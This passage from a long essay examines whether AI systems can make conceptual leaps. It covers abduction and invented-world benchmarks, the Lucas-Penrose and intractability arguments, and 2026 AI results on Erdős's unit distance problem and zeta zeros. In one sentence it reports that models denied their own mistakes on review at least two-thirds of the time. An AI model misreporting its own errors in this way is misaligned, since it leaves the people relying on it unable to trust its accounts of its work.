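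Tests on everyday cases show that models are better at judging explanations than at producing them. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 27 sets of problems in *AbductionBench*. On one set about everyday causes and effects, models picked exactly the right explanations from a list 74.7% of the time, but only 47.5% of the explanations they wrote were judged correct. The judge compared these with a reference answer, so it may have rejected some good alternatives. In another task, models named the culprit in a cyberattack after each new batch of clues, and they rarely changed their first answer. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally did worse at abduction than at deduction on simple logical arguments.

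To test models on problems outside their training text, researchers invent worlds with their own rules. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave models small worlds of this kind and asked for the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The models did reasonably well in simple worlds and much worse in complicated ones, even after reward training.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces Elenchos, a test that uses formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a tiny language in which every program is a function. The test gives a model the original system and a second one whose rules may have been secretly altered. The model must say whether anything has changed and which rules are responsible. Models often noticed a change but struggled to identify the altered rules. When two altered rules interacted,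 models frequently found only some of the alterations. Longer reasoning helped only modestly, though that finding is preliminary.

#### Physics with different laws

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro plain descriptions of what people would see in three worlds. In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so a block that someone pulls steadily reaches its full speed at once and stops when the pull stops. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster than light ones and smoke rises because its natural place is above. In the third, everything measurable in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second. A spring that swings 10 cm at first swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, and a hot drink cools and a spinning top slows at the same rate.

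Each model did five runs in each world, and each run had four stages. The model inferred rules from the observations, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, predicted new situations, and checked its work for mistakes. Each stage used a new session that contained only the text of earlier answers. Zhang banned words such as "inertia" and "energy" so that the models could not rely on textbook vocabulary. To pass a run, a model had to get the first three stages right, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be concise and well organised.

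| World | Runs that inferred acceptable rules | Runs that passed overall |
|---|---|---|
| Force proportional to speed | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Everything shrinks 1% a second | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Only the first column bears on Zahavy's argument, and its results are much better than those in the second. Models inferred acceptable rules for unfamiliar physics in 28 of 45 runs. In the first world, GPT-5.5 did so in all five runs, three of which still failed, but only because the rules were badly organised.

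The failures fit the worry that models rely on their training text. In the first world, Gemini fell back on Newton's law in four of its five runs. In Aristotle's world, one Claude run predicted how a feather would fall in a vacuum, which that world does not allow. In the shrinking world, none of the 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model had treated energy as the thing that shrinks. A spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% a second, the swing would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds. Models had trouble with the idea that one rate governs springs, drinks and tops, even when they described each one correctly. When a run contained a mistake, the model denied it on review at least two-thirds of the time.

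These rules describe regularities that are more or less visible in the observations, so Zahavy could call finding them induction. A harder test would require something that nobody can observe directly.

#### A hidden individual behind many objects

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *ULTRADISCOVERY*. Its world has five areas, each with its own objects and instruments. The introduction presents each object to the agent as a separate individual that works at its own rate, and the examples fit this description exactly. But some objects share a hidden label, and those with the same label are really one individual that takes turns among them. If three objects share a label, each works only a third of the time. At the end of every cycle, maintenance merges the world's 36 objects into nine individuals, so most objects go idle and everything seems to stall.

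The agent has to explain the stall. It gets 200 actions, such as reading an instrument or adjusting an object, and receives no score or hints. Near the end it must predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen. The designers, who knew the answer, scripted a route that collects the information needed for this prediction in 39 actions. The researchers helped some agents with a document describing the hidden law in general terms, and some with records from different areas already lined up.

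Eleven models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Without the document, they gave up their taught theory in 46.1% of episodes on average, but none proposed the hidden label or redescribed the world in new variables. With the document, they carried out about three times as many interventions but established only about one more of the world's eighteen findings. No model made an exact prediction. Asking agents to criticise themselves, test rival accounts or evolve a set of theories added less than half a finding.

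The agents failed partly because they did not collect the evidence. The law requires three changes in thinking, each based on findings from three areas, and only 11 of 512 episodes had all the evidence for even one change. In 6 of those 11, the agent stated the change. Missing evidence was not the only problem, because a model still failed to make the exact prediction when the researchers put the complete record from the scripted route into a single prompt.

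Two stronger systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, established 7.6 and 7.1 findings per episode, compared with 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. Li and colleagues ran both systems inside their makers' own agent software, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the models. Claude Fable 5.1 redescribed the world in new variables in five of its eight episodes without the document. In one of those five, it predicted two of the three readings exactly and missed the third by one. With 600 actions and both kinds of help, it made one exact prediction. Neither system ever proposed the hidden label unaided.

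### "Cannot" or "does so unreliably"

Zahavy claims that models are structurally incapable of abduction, so a single exception would refute him. Claude Fable 5.1's new variables are hard to explain away, because Li and colleagues wrote the world themselves and gave the model no document describing the law in those episodes. The 28 acceptable sets of rules in Zhang's worlds also count against him, unless he reclassifies every new rule a model finds as induction, which would make his claim unfalsifiable.

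AI systems still have a poor record on the kind of jump he has in mind. The hidden label is an identity claim, like the equivalence principle, because it says that things which look separate are one. No system proposed it unaided. In Farmer's example, Claude proposed an identity, but both halves were already in the literature, and an agent that has to discover both halves itself has more to do. Almost every physicist alive in 1907 would also have failed Zahavy's test. Li and colleagues did not test human volunteers, so nobody knows how many people would have found the label in 200 actions.

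The evidence so far suggests that language models can form new explanations, but unreliably. They often infer a new rule when they are given the observations. They do much worse when they have to gather the observations themselves, and worse still when the explanation requires something unseen. The gap between the eleven models and the two newer systems is a reason to doubt that this limit is fixed, but results from two systems in one invented world cannot settle the question. Testing Zahavy's example would require a model trained only on text from before Einstein's discovery.

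## The objection that humans are machines too

Einstein did pass Zahavy's test, and he passed it with a brain, which is a physical object. People often point this out to anyone who claims that no machine could make a conceptual leap. Their objection is that these three statements cannot all be true:

1. No machine can make a conceptual leap.
2. People make conceptual leaps.
3. A computer could in principle do whatever a human brain does.

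If statements 2 and 3 are true, a computer that imitated Einstein's brain would make a leap, so statement 1 is false. Philosophers call this a reductio ad absurdum, because it draws a conclusion from a claim that the claim's supporters reject, in this case that people are not machines. Hardly anyone doubts that people make leaps, so a sceptic who wants to keep statement 1 has to deny statement 3, which is roughly computationalism, the view that human thought is a process a computer could in principle carry out.

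The main support for statement 3 is an argument from physics, which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out and then reject in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. The argument is that a brain is a finite physical system, that physical laws determine how it changes, and that a universal computer can simulate any such system as precisely as anyone likes. The last step is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Landgrebe and Smith are right that this principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.

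### What the objection proves

If the objection is sound, it proves that some program would make conceptual leaps, given enough time and memory. It doesn't show how to write that program, how long it would have to run, or whether training on text would produce it. Einstein's brain and a pocket calculator are both machines, but only the brain made conceptual leaps, so the objection can't show that today's language models make them.

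A theorem about neural networks leaves the same gap. Around 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes. If making a leap means giving the right output for some input, then some network can do it. But the theorem guarantees only that the right settings exist, and as Landgrebe and Smith point out, training may never find them.

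The objection is more useful as a test of other arguments. One can replace "machine" with "person" in an argument that machines cannot make leaps and check whether its premises are still true. People also have finite time and face the same number of combinations of ideas, yet they make leaps, so that number cannot by itself rule out leaps for machines. Zahavy's argument passes the test because people have bodies and language models do not.

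### Gödel's theorem

A sceptic whose argument fails the test has to say what people have that no machine could have. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought he had found it in mathematics. He started from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel showed how to write a formula, G, for any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, where G amounts to "this system cannot prove this formula". If the system proved G, it would have proved something false. So a consistent system does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

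Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, with its starting assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules. The machine cannot produce its own G, but a person looking at it from outside can see that G is true. Adding G to the machine's axioms would make a different machine with a new G. Turing had already remarked that a person can only outdo one machine at a time in this way. Lucas replied that one is enough, because people who think the mind is a machine have to name a single machine that does everything a mind does, and any machine they name will fail to produce its own G.

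The standard answer is that Lucas can't assert G without knowing that the machine is consistent. Gödel proved that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional statement as well as Lucas can. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, and it isn't clear that people can establish theirs. Lucas conceded in 1961 that there is no absolute proof of consistency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised the problem with him before the paper came out.

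Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and correct them. An inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people don't believe, for example, that they live on Mars. But people could have an inconsistency that nobody has noticed. Language models also fit his description of people better than his description of machines. He assumed that a machine making random choices would choose only among steps that could not lead to a contradiction. Language models have no such restriction, and they often contradict themselves and sometimes detect the contradiction.

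Other critics accepted the logic but doubted that people could carry it out. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that writing G for a system requires understanding the system thoroughly, and that the system describing a human mind may be too complicated for any human to understand. C. H. Whiteley had offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this does not show that other people have a different kind of mind from his.

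The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of his newer version. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel formula of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But if I am F, I cannot see more than F′ can prove. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

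The contradiction may come from a different premise, that I know my reasoning is sound. If I am a consistent formal system, I cannot prove my own consistency, so I can give up that premise and still believe that I am a machine. Penrose concluded instead that consciousness arises from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, observes that mathematicians generally accept the proofs that certain problems are not computable, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No proof that thought is not computable has been as widely accepted.

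Lucas's argument would not help sceptics much even if it succeeded. He granted that engineers could build a machine to imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour, and that machines would do some of these things better than people. He denied only that a single machine could imitate them all, and he admitted that the question each machine cannot answer is "niggling". His argument therefore allows that a machine could discover natural selection.

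Robert Marks, a professor of computer science, also denies statement 3. In *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil*, an excerpt from his 2022 book *Non-Computable You*, he claims that Turing's own work shows humans to be non-computable. He also argues, independently of that claim, that when a computer search finds a surprising solution, the credit belongs to the programmer who chose the set of solutions to explore, and he offers Go as an example. By that rule, the inventors of Go should get the credit for the move that won Lee Sedol the fourth game against AlphaGo, since they chose the set of legal moves. The rule fits language models even less well, because their engineers chose a set that contains every text anyone could write and so would get credit for all future science.

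### Uses that nobody can list

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that living things can find new uses for objects in a way no algorithm can. Their standard example, in *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021), is a screwdriver. It can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. They say its uses cannot be completely listed, and no rule can derive the next use from the earlier ones. In 2022 they and the biologist Johannes Jaeger applied this to AI, arguing that an algorithm can only work with the possibilities its designers have defined, while organisms keep finding and using new ones.

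The screwdriver example shows less than it seems to. A language model can in principle write any text, including a description of any use that a person could put into words, so its designers don't have to define the uses in advance. Nobody has a rule that picks out the descriptions of uses that work. People find out by trying the screwdriver, and an agent that controls a robot arm could do the same.

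To keep the argument, its defenders have to say that organisms recognise good possibilities by some means that no program could imitate, and so deny statement 3. Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke, accept this in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). They think an algorithm can only start once someone has turned a vague situation into a definite problem, and that organisms do this all the time. This describes a hard part of discovery well, and Newell, Shaw and Simon also counted formulating the problem as part of creative thinking. But language models routinely turn vague requests into definite tasks, though often badly, so the claim that no algorithm can do it looks too strong.

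### Physical, but beyond anyone's models

Landgrebe and Smith deny that thought involves anything non-physical. They accept that a computer could simulate a brain if someone had the right equations and starting conditions, but they claim that nobody will ever have them. Simulating a brain exactly would mean specifying the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings they exchange energy and information with.

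They also think that learning from data cannot fill the gap, because human behaviour is non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if one case followed for a long time gives the same average as many cases taken together. Their counterexample, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a repeated bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. If each player starts with $100, the average over all players grows by 5% a round, to about $13,000 after 100 rounds. But a typical player wins half the rounds and is left with 52 cents, so a forecast from the average would mislead nearly every player.

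Landgrebe and Smith argue that a system trained on past human behaviour is not guaranteed to work in future situations, because those situations come from a different distribution. But people also learn from the past, and they cope with new situations fairly well. The argument also has little bearing on mathematics, because the facts about prime numbers do not change between training and use.

They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a changing world. One path is enough for the objection, as long as it includes a leap. Their main claim is that nobody could build such a simulation, but statement 1 follows from that only if a machine must model a brain to make leaps, and they give no reason to think it must.

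Sceptics answer the evidence from AI's performance by arguing that benchmarks are unreliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved in a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce the reference solutions from memory. These are fair criticisms of benchmarks, but they do not apply to a famous open problem, which has no known answer for a model to memorise.

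### Machines of another kind

Someone can accept that people are machines and still think that AI systems are a different kind of machine. Deutsch, for example, argued in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* that the laws of physics make human-like AI possible in principle, but that the field had never made any progress towards it. He thought that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that nobody understood how they do it. He blamed the assumption that minds learn by generalising from repeated experience for this lack of progress. Like Karl Popper, he believed that minds guess and then criticise their guesses, and he expected that building a mind would take a breakthrough in philosophy.

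Deutsch can therefore fully accept the objection and still deny that any existing machine makes leaps. He wrote before language models, and "no progress" is no longer a reasonable description. His theory of knowledge also fits some of the new systems better than he might have expected. FunSearch generates programs and discards those that fail, which is closer to guessing and criticising than to generalising from experience. But the criticism is a score that people wrote in advance, and Deutsch's complaint would apply to that.

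In *We Aren't Just Computers*, Aaron Hertzmann, a computer scientist who writes about art, responds to the suggestion that humans are just computers. He says we may be computers, depending on the definition. He is a materialist, but he thinks computation is mostly an analogy for the brain. Nineteenth-century scientists learnt that people, like steam engines, burn fuel for energy. The comparison is useful for counting calories, but it does not make people engines. Hertzmann compares those who think the question of whether we are computers is settled to the physicist Albert Michelson, who thought most of physics was complete shortly before relativity overturned it.

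This is a good reason not to be confident about statement 3, but ignorance about the brain doesn't support statement 1 either. Hertzmann is also discussing a different subject, art. He argues that computers cannot be artists partly because people care about art as the work of other people, and he would not count a beautiful pattern left by a tidal wave as art. A proof or a theory of gravity does not lose value in the same way if a machine produced it.

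*The New Associationism* (2026) argues that AI may teach us about human learning, but it also lists several real differences between people and AI systems. AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use learning methods with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways that people do not. Any of these differences might explain why a model misses a leap that a person would make. But a list of differences is not enough, because aeroplanes differ from birds in many ways and still fly. The sceptic has to say which difference matters and test it, as Zahavy tried to do with embodiment.

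### Billions of minds

A sceptic can also accept that people search for ideas as machines do, but argue that they search on a scale AI cannot match. No single person has to be good at making leaps if billions of people are trying, drawing on what they inherit from evolution and a long culture.

If each of the 8 billion people alive had one new thought a minute for 16 hours a day, that search would cover about 7.7 trillion thoughts a day. If people divided up the combinations of 100,000 concepts, with one combination per thought, they would get through every pair in under a minute, every triple in about three weeks and every combination of four in about 1,500 years. In reality they cover far less, because most people think about much the same things, but humanity still has enough thinking time for a very broad search.

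Leaps are also rare for any one person. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever lived. If they produced 10,000 ideas as important as natural selection, which is a generous guess, that is about one for every 12 million people. The chance that a random group of 1,000 people would produce even one is less than one in 10,000. Even if only ten million people ever had the education and free time to produce such ideas, that is one idea for every thousand people. Patel was puzzled in 2023 by models' lack of discoveries, but the same lack would not be odd in a person, though Patel could answer that no person ever had a model's memory.

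A company can run millions of copies of a model, but they will be less varied than millions of people. Bisht and colleagues found that even different models often propose much the same hypotheses, and that a single model repeats itself even more. A group of people finds more than one person does partly because its members have read different books, hold different grudges and make different mistakes. I expect this variety to matter most where nobody knows which direction to search in.

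Culture gives people less of an advantage, because language models learn from the written part of it. But they miss skills that nobody wrote down, such as a good physicist's sense of which idea is worth pursuing.

Evolution's search was far larger than any that people have done. About 10³⁰ single-celled organisms are alive today. If that many had divided once a year for 3 billion years, there would have been about 3 × 10³⁹ divisions, each a chance for a mutation. But the results had to reach each brain through the genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits a letter. Ten trillion tokens of training text take up about 40 terabytes, more than 50,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to hold a stock of ready-made ideas about physics. It has to supply a way of learning, and finding one took an enormous search.

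Evolution is evidence that search can lead to conceptual leaps. It makes small random changes and keeps those that help organisms reproduce, without foresight, and it produced Einstein. A sceptic can object that this took 3 billion years, but that shows only that the search was slow, and engineers do not have to repeat it from the beginning.

### Learning to be human from data

The objection does not answer people who accept that a thinking machine is possible but deny that training can produce one. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a theorem that it cannot. They grant computationalism for the sake of argument and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

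They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can collect error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The standard for success is also very low. The program only has to behave as a person might slightly more often than chance, and the method may fail most of the time. "Slightly" means by at least 1/nᵈ, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and d is any fixed number. If n is 10,000 and d is 2, one extra success in 100 million attempts is enough.

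Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for Dr Ingenia would also solve a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples that each pair a string of bits, x, with a single bit, y. Either a short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, meaning that a fast solution would give fast solutions to every problem in NP. The proof goes like this:

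1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist, since otherwise no short program could do so. If it does not, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found something better than chance.

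A fast learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not change this, because NP-hard problems may still need more than polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look human only in careless tests.

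Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn how people behave, but the proof tests it on examples that have nothing to do with people, so a method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on those examples. The proof is valid only if the method has to learn any pattern that a computer can efficiently generate examples of, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some of those patterns are not learnable.

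Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the behaviour being human. One could replace human behaviour with the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection and "prove" that no one can train a network to recognise those photographs, though networks have done so since 2012. The same proof would also imply that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is infeasible.

Language models are another example, since they predict one kind of human behaviour, the choice of the next word, far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so success at one size does not refute it. That is true, but it also means the theorem cannot rule out success in situations of the size people actually deal with.

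One could try to repair the proof by finding some human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages with a secret key, for example, and no method could learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this is not a natural or interesting problem, because leaving the right things out of the training data can always make learning impossible. He thinks a real repair would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and allow for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Children presumably have a strong inductive bias, because they learn to behave like people from far fewer examples than a language model needs. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like behaviour unlearnable, not that he has proved it learnable.

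Guerzhoy later turned the human example against claims of intractability more generally. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he argues that if physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He thinks the first is easier to believe. A third possibility is that the problem becomes intractable as it grows but was manageable at the one size evolution had to solve, given something like 10³⁹ tries.

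Even if the theorem were sound, it would have limited bearing on conceptual leaps, because it is about imitating people, and a machine could prove a new theorem in a way that no person would. Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger point when they insist that a possible machine may be infeasible to build. Guerzhoy found that a surprising number of sceptical arguments, including ones that sound more sweeping, depend on what models can learn from a realistic amount of data. Pointing out that humans are machines too does not answer those arguments.

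### Which arguments survive

| Argument | Does it survive the objection? | What its defenders still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| There are too many combinations to search | No, because people face the same number | What people have that no machine could have |
| Gödel's theorem sets minds apart (Lucas, Penrose) | Only by denying that a computer could do what a brain does | That people know they are consistent, and that this matters for leaps |
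| The programmer deserves the credit (Marks) | Only by denying the same thing | Why the inventors of Go don't deserve the credit for Lee Sedol's moves |
| Organisms find uses that nobody can list (Kauffman, Roli and Jaeger) | Only by denying the same thing | That no program could recognise a good new use |
| Nobody can model a brain (Landgrebe and Smith) | Yes | That a machine must be a model of a brain to make leaps |
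| AI systems are machines of another kind (Deutsch, Hertzmann) | Yes, as a claim about existing systems | Which difference matters |
| People have evolution, culture and billions of minds | Yes, as a claim about scale and variety | That AI cannot match them |
| Learning to be human from data is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | Yes | That the theorem applies to human behaviour |
| Models only recombine their training text | Yes, because people learn from more than text | That training with rewards cannot take models further |
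| Models cannot form new explanations (Zahavy) | Yes, because people have bodies | That a new explanation requires one |

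## Mathematical ideas found by AI in 2026

Mathematics is the easiest place to look for evidence about conceptual leaps. A proof is right or wrong no matter who found it, so only the originality of the idea is open to debate. In 2026, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and specialists have discussed at length how original the solutions are.

### Pairs of points one unit apart

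Erdős's unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. With unit spacing, nine points in a row have eight such pairs, and nine in a three-by-three grid have 12. A large square grid has about 2n, because almost every point has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

In 1946 Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. If each step is 1/√1105 long, two points are one unit apart whenever they lie a steps across and b steps up with a² + b² = 1105. The solutions are 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Since a and b can be swapped and either can be negative, each point has 32 partners, and a large grid has about 16n such pairs.

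The number 1105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each distinct prime like these, one more than a multiple of four, doubles the number of partners. Including the next such prime, 29, gives 64 partners, but the grid then needs about 29 times as many points to make up for the finer spacing. Each further doubling requires a larger increase in points. The number of pairs therefore grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the term C/log log n slowly shrinks to zero as n grows.

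Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε greater than zero, every large enough set of n points in the plane has fewer than n^(1 + ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed the conjecture. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

### How the model beat the grid

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ greater than zero, it constructed arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and shortened it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proof starts from an old way of interpreting Erdős's grid.

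The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is √−1. In this system, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies one unit from zero, so adding it to any point moves that point by one unit. Each additional prime that factors this way adds another choice of which factor to put on top, which causes the doubling.

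Mathematicians can do the same in other number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions with the roots of some equation. The degree of a field is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi. The obvious way to improve on Erdős is to choose one field of higher degree and take larger and larger pieces of it. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Will Sawin points out that this only leads back to Erdős's bound. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and moved to fields of ever higher degree. The construction then goes like this:

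1. A number in a field of degree 2f has f positions in the plane, not counting mirror images. A number built from √2 and i, for example, has one position if √2 means 1.414… and another if it means −1.414…, because the rules of arithmetic are the same for both.
2. Collect all the numbers, with denominators of a fixed size, that lie within a distance R of the centre in every position.
3. Some numbers in the field lie exactly one unit from zero in every position. Adding one of them to a number in the collection gives another number in the collection, unless the first was near the edge.
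4. Draw only the first position of each number. These are the n points, and each addition in step 3 gives a pair one unit apart.

The number of points grows like Aᶠ and the number of pairs like Bᶠ, where A and B are constants. If B is larger than A, n points give about n^(log B / log A) pairs, and the exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on f. With A = 100 and B = 110, for example, the exponent is about 1.02 for any number of points.

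To keep B above A, the proof needs fields whose degree rises without limit while their numbers stay about equally closely packed. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed that such fields exist, in endless chains called infinite class field towers. Number theorists also knew how to find towers in which one prime, such as 101, splits completely at every stage, which provides f choices like the one between 2 + i and 2 − i. Factorisation in these fields is not always unique, which rules out some of the choices. A counting argument like one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose guarantees that enough remain.

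Alon and colleagues work out one example in full, with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With that exponent, n would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra 6 × 10⁻³⁸ doubled the number of pairs. Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114 (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*), which means the number of pairs per point rises by about 1% each time the number of points doubles.

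### What people contributed to the disproof

OpenAI tested a model trained for general reasoning on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. The model wrote the proof in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of the other problems the model failed to solve.

The mathematicians who checked the proof saw only an edited version of the model's working. Alon and colleagues reprint an excerpt that includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look". The excerpt also includes the idea that fields of enormous degree might give the best arrangements, and so might be a source of counterexamples instead of a nuisance. This is the central idea of the proof, and nothing suggests that a person supplied it.

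People improved the model's proof considerably. The model had used many splitting primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a check of the main argument in 14,831 lines of Lean. The check assumes two older theorems about towers.

### New idea or new combination

Experts disagree about how original the proof is. The number theorist Arul Shankar wrote that it shows models are capable of "original ingenious ideas". But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". *A Discovery by Accident?* argues that every technique in the proof already existed and only the combination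 is new.

The same is true of natural selection, so better questions are how far apart the parts were and what joining them made possible.

The ideas combined in the disproof were more closely related than the headlines suggested. Erdős's grid already used the arithmetic of a number field, and people had considered trying other fields. Others had used infinite class field towers to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Alon and colleagues point out that those problems are naturally high-dimensional, so using points from a high-dimensional lattice makes sense. The disproof depends on doing the same for points in a plane, which few people would think to do.

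Thomas Bloom says that to find the counterexample, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove Erdős's conjecture, want to extend Erdős's construction to other number fields, and know class field theory well. He calls the new construction a natural generalisation in hindsight, though a "highly non-trivial" one. Harvard's Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

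Gowers proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If Wood is right, one hint, that the conjecture is false, would have been enough for that group. But guessing whether a conjecture is true is part of discovery, and in 80 years almost nobody had guessed that this one was false. Gowers says he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture. He had first thought the model had proved it, which he believes would have taken deep insight, whereas patience and trial and error can produce a counterexample.

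Wood also complains that the proof did not cite earlier papers in which the mathematicians found very similar ideas. She says this would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew those papers. The similarity is also a reason to think the proof is less original than it first looked.

On the ladder of leaps, the disproof was a link when OpenAI announced it, but it soon became something closer to a method. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. The model gets credit for the link but shares credit for the method, because people made this second application.

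### What an unguided search would have needed

The conjecture is about what happens as n grows to infinity, so no single arrangement of points can refute it, and searching through arrangements would not have worked. The search had to be among descriptions of infinite families of arrangements. In the example that Alon and colleagues work out, the limit they give on the number of points has about 6 × 10¹⁸ digits even for f = 1.

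The number of descriptions a search must try depends on how many concepts it has to find at once. If there are 100,000 mathematical concepts, and working out what one could do for the problem takes 100,000 tokens, then trying each in turn would cost about $10,000 at a dollar per million tokens. This is cheap because the problem is already fixed. But Alon and colleagues trace the argument to three earlier sources: Golod and Shafarevich, Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and a paper by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Trying every set of three concepts at the same rate would cost about $17 trillion.

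The model must therefore have had a good way to choose what to try, or have found the parts one at a time. Knowing the literature of every field would help with both, as would being free of the habits that people in one field share. An amateur used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao says that everyone had begun that problem with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas.

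### More zeros on the line

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that its zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, all lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from some that are easy to list. This is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the remaining zeros lie on the line, and in August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude raised this to 67.2%.

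The result was a by-product of an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. According to Anthropic, the model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and over a day and a half it directed about 60 sub-agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, which would cost $31 at a dollar per million.

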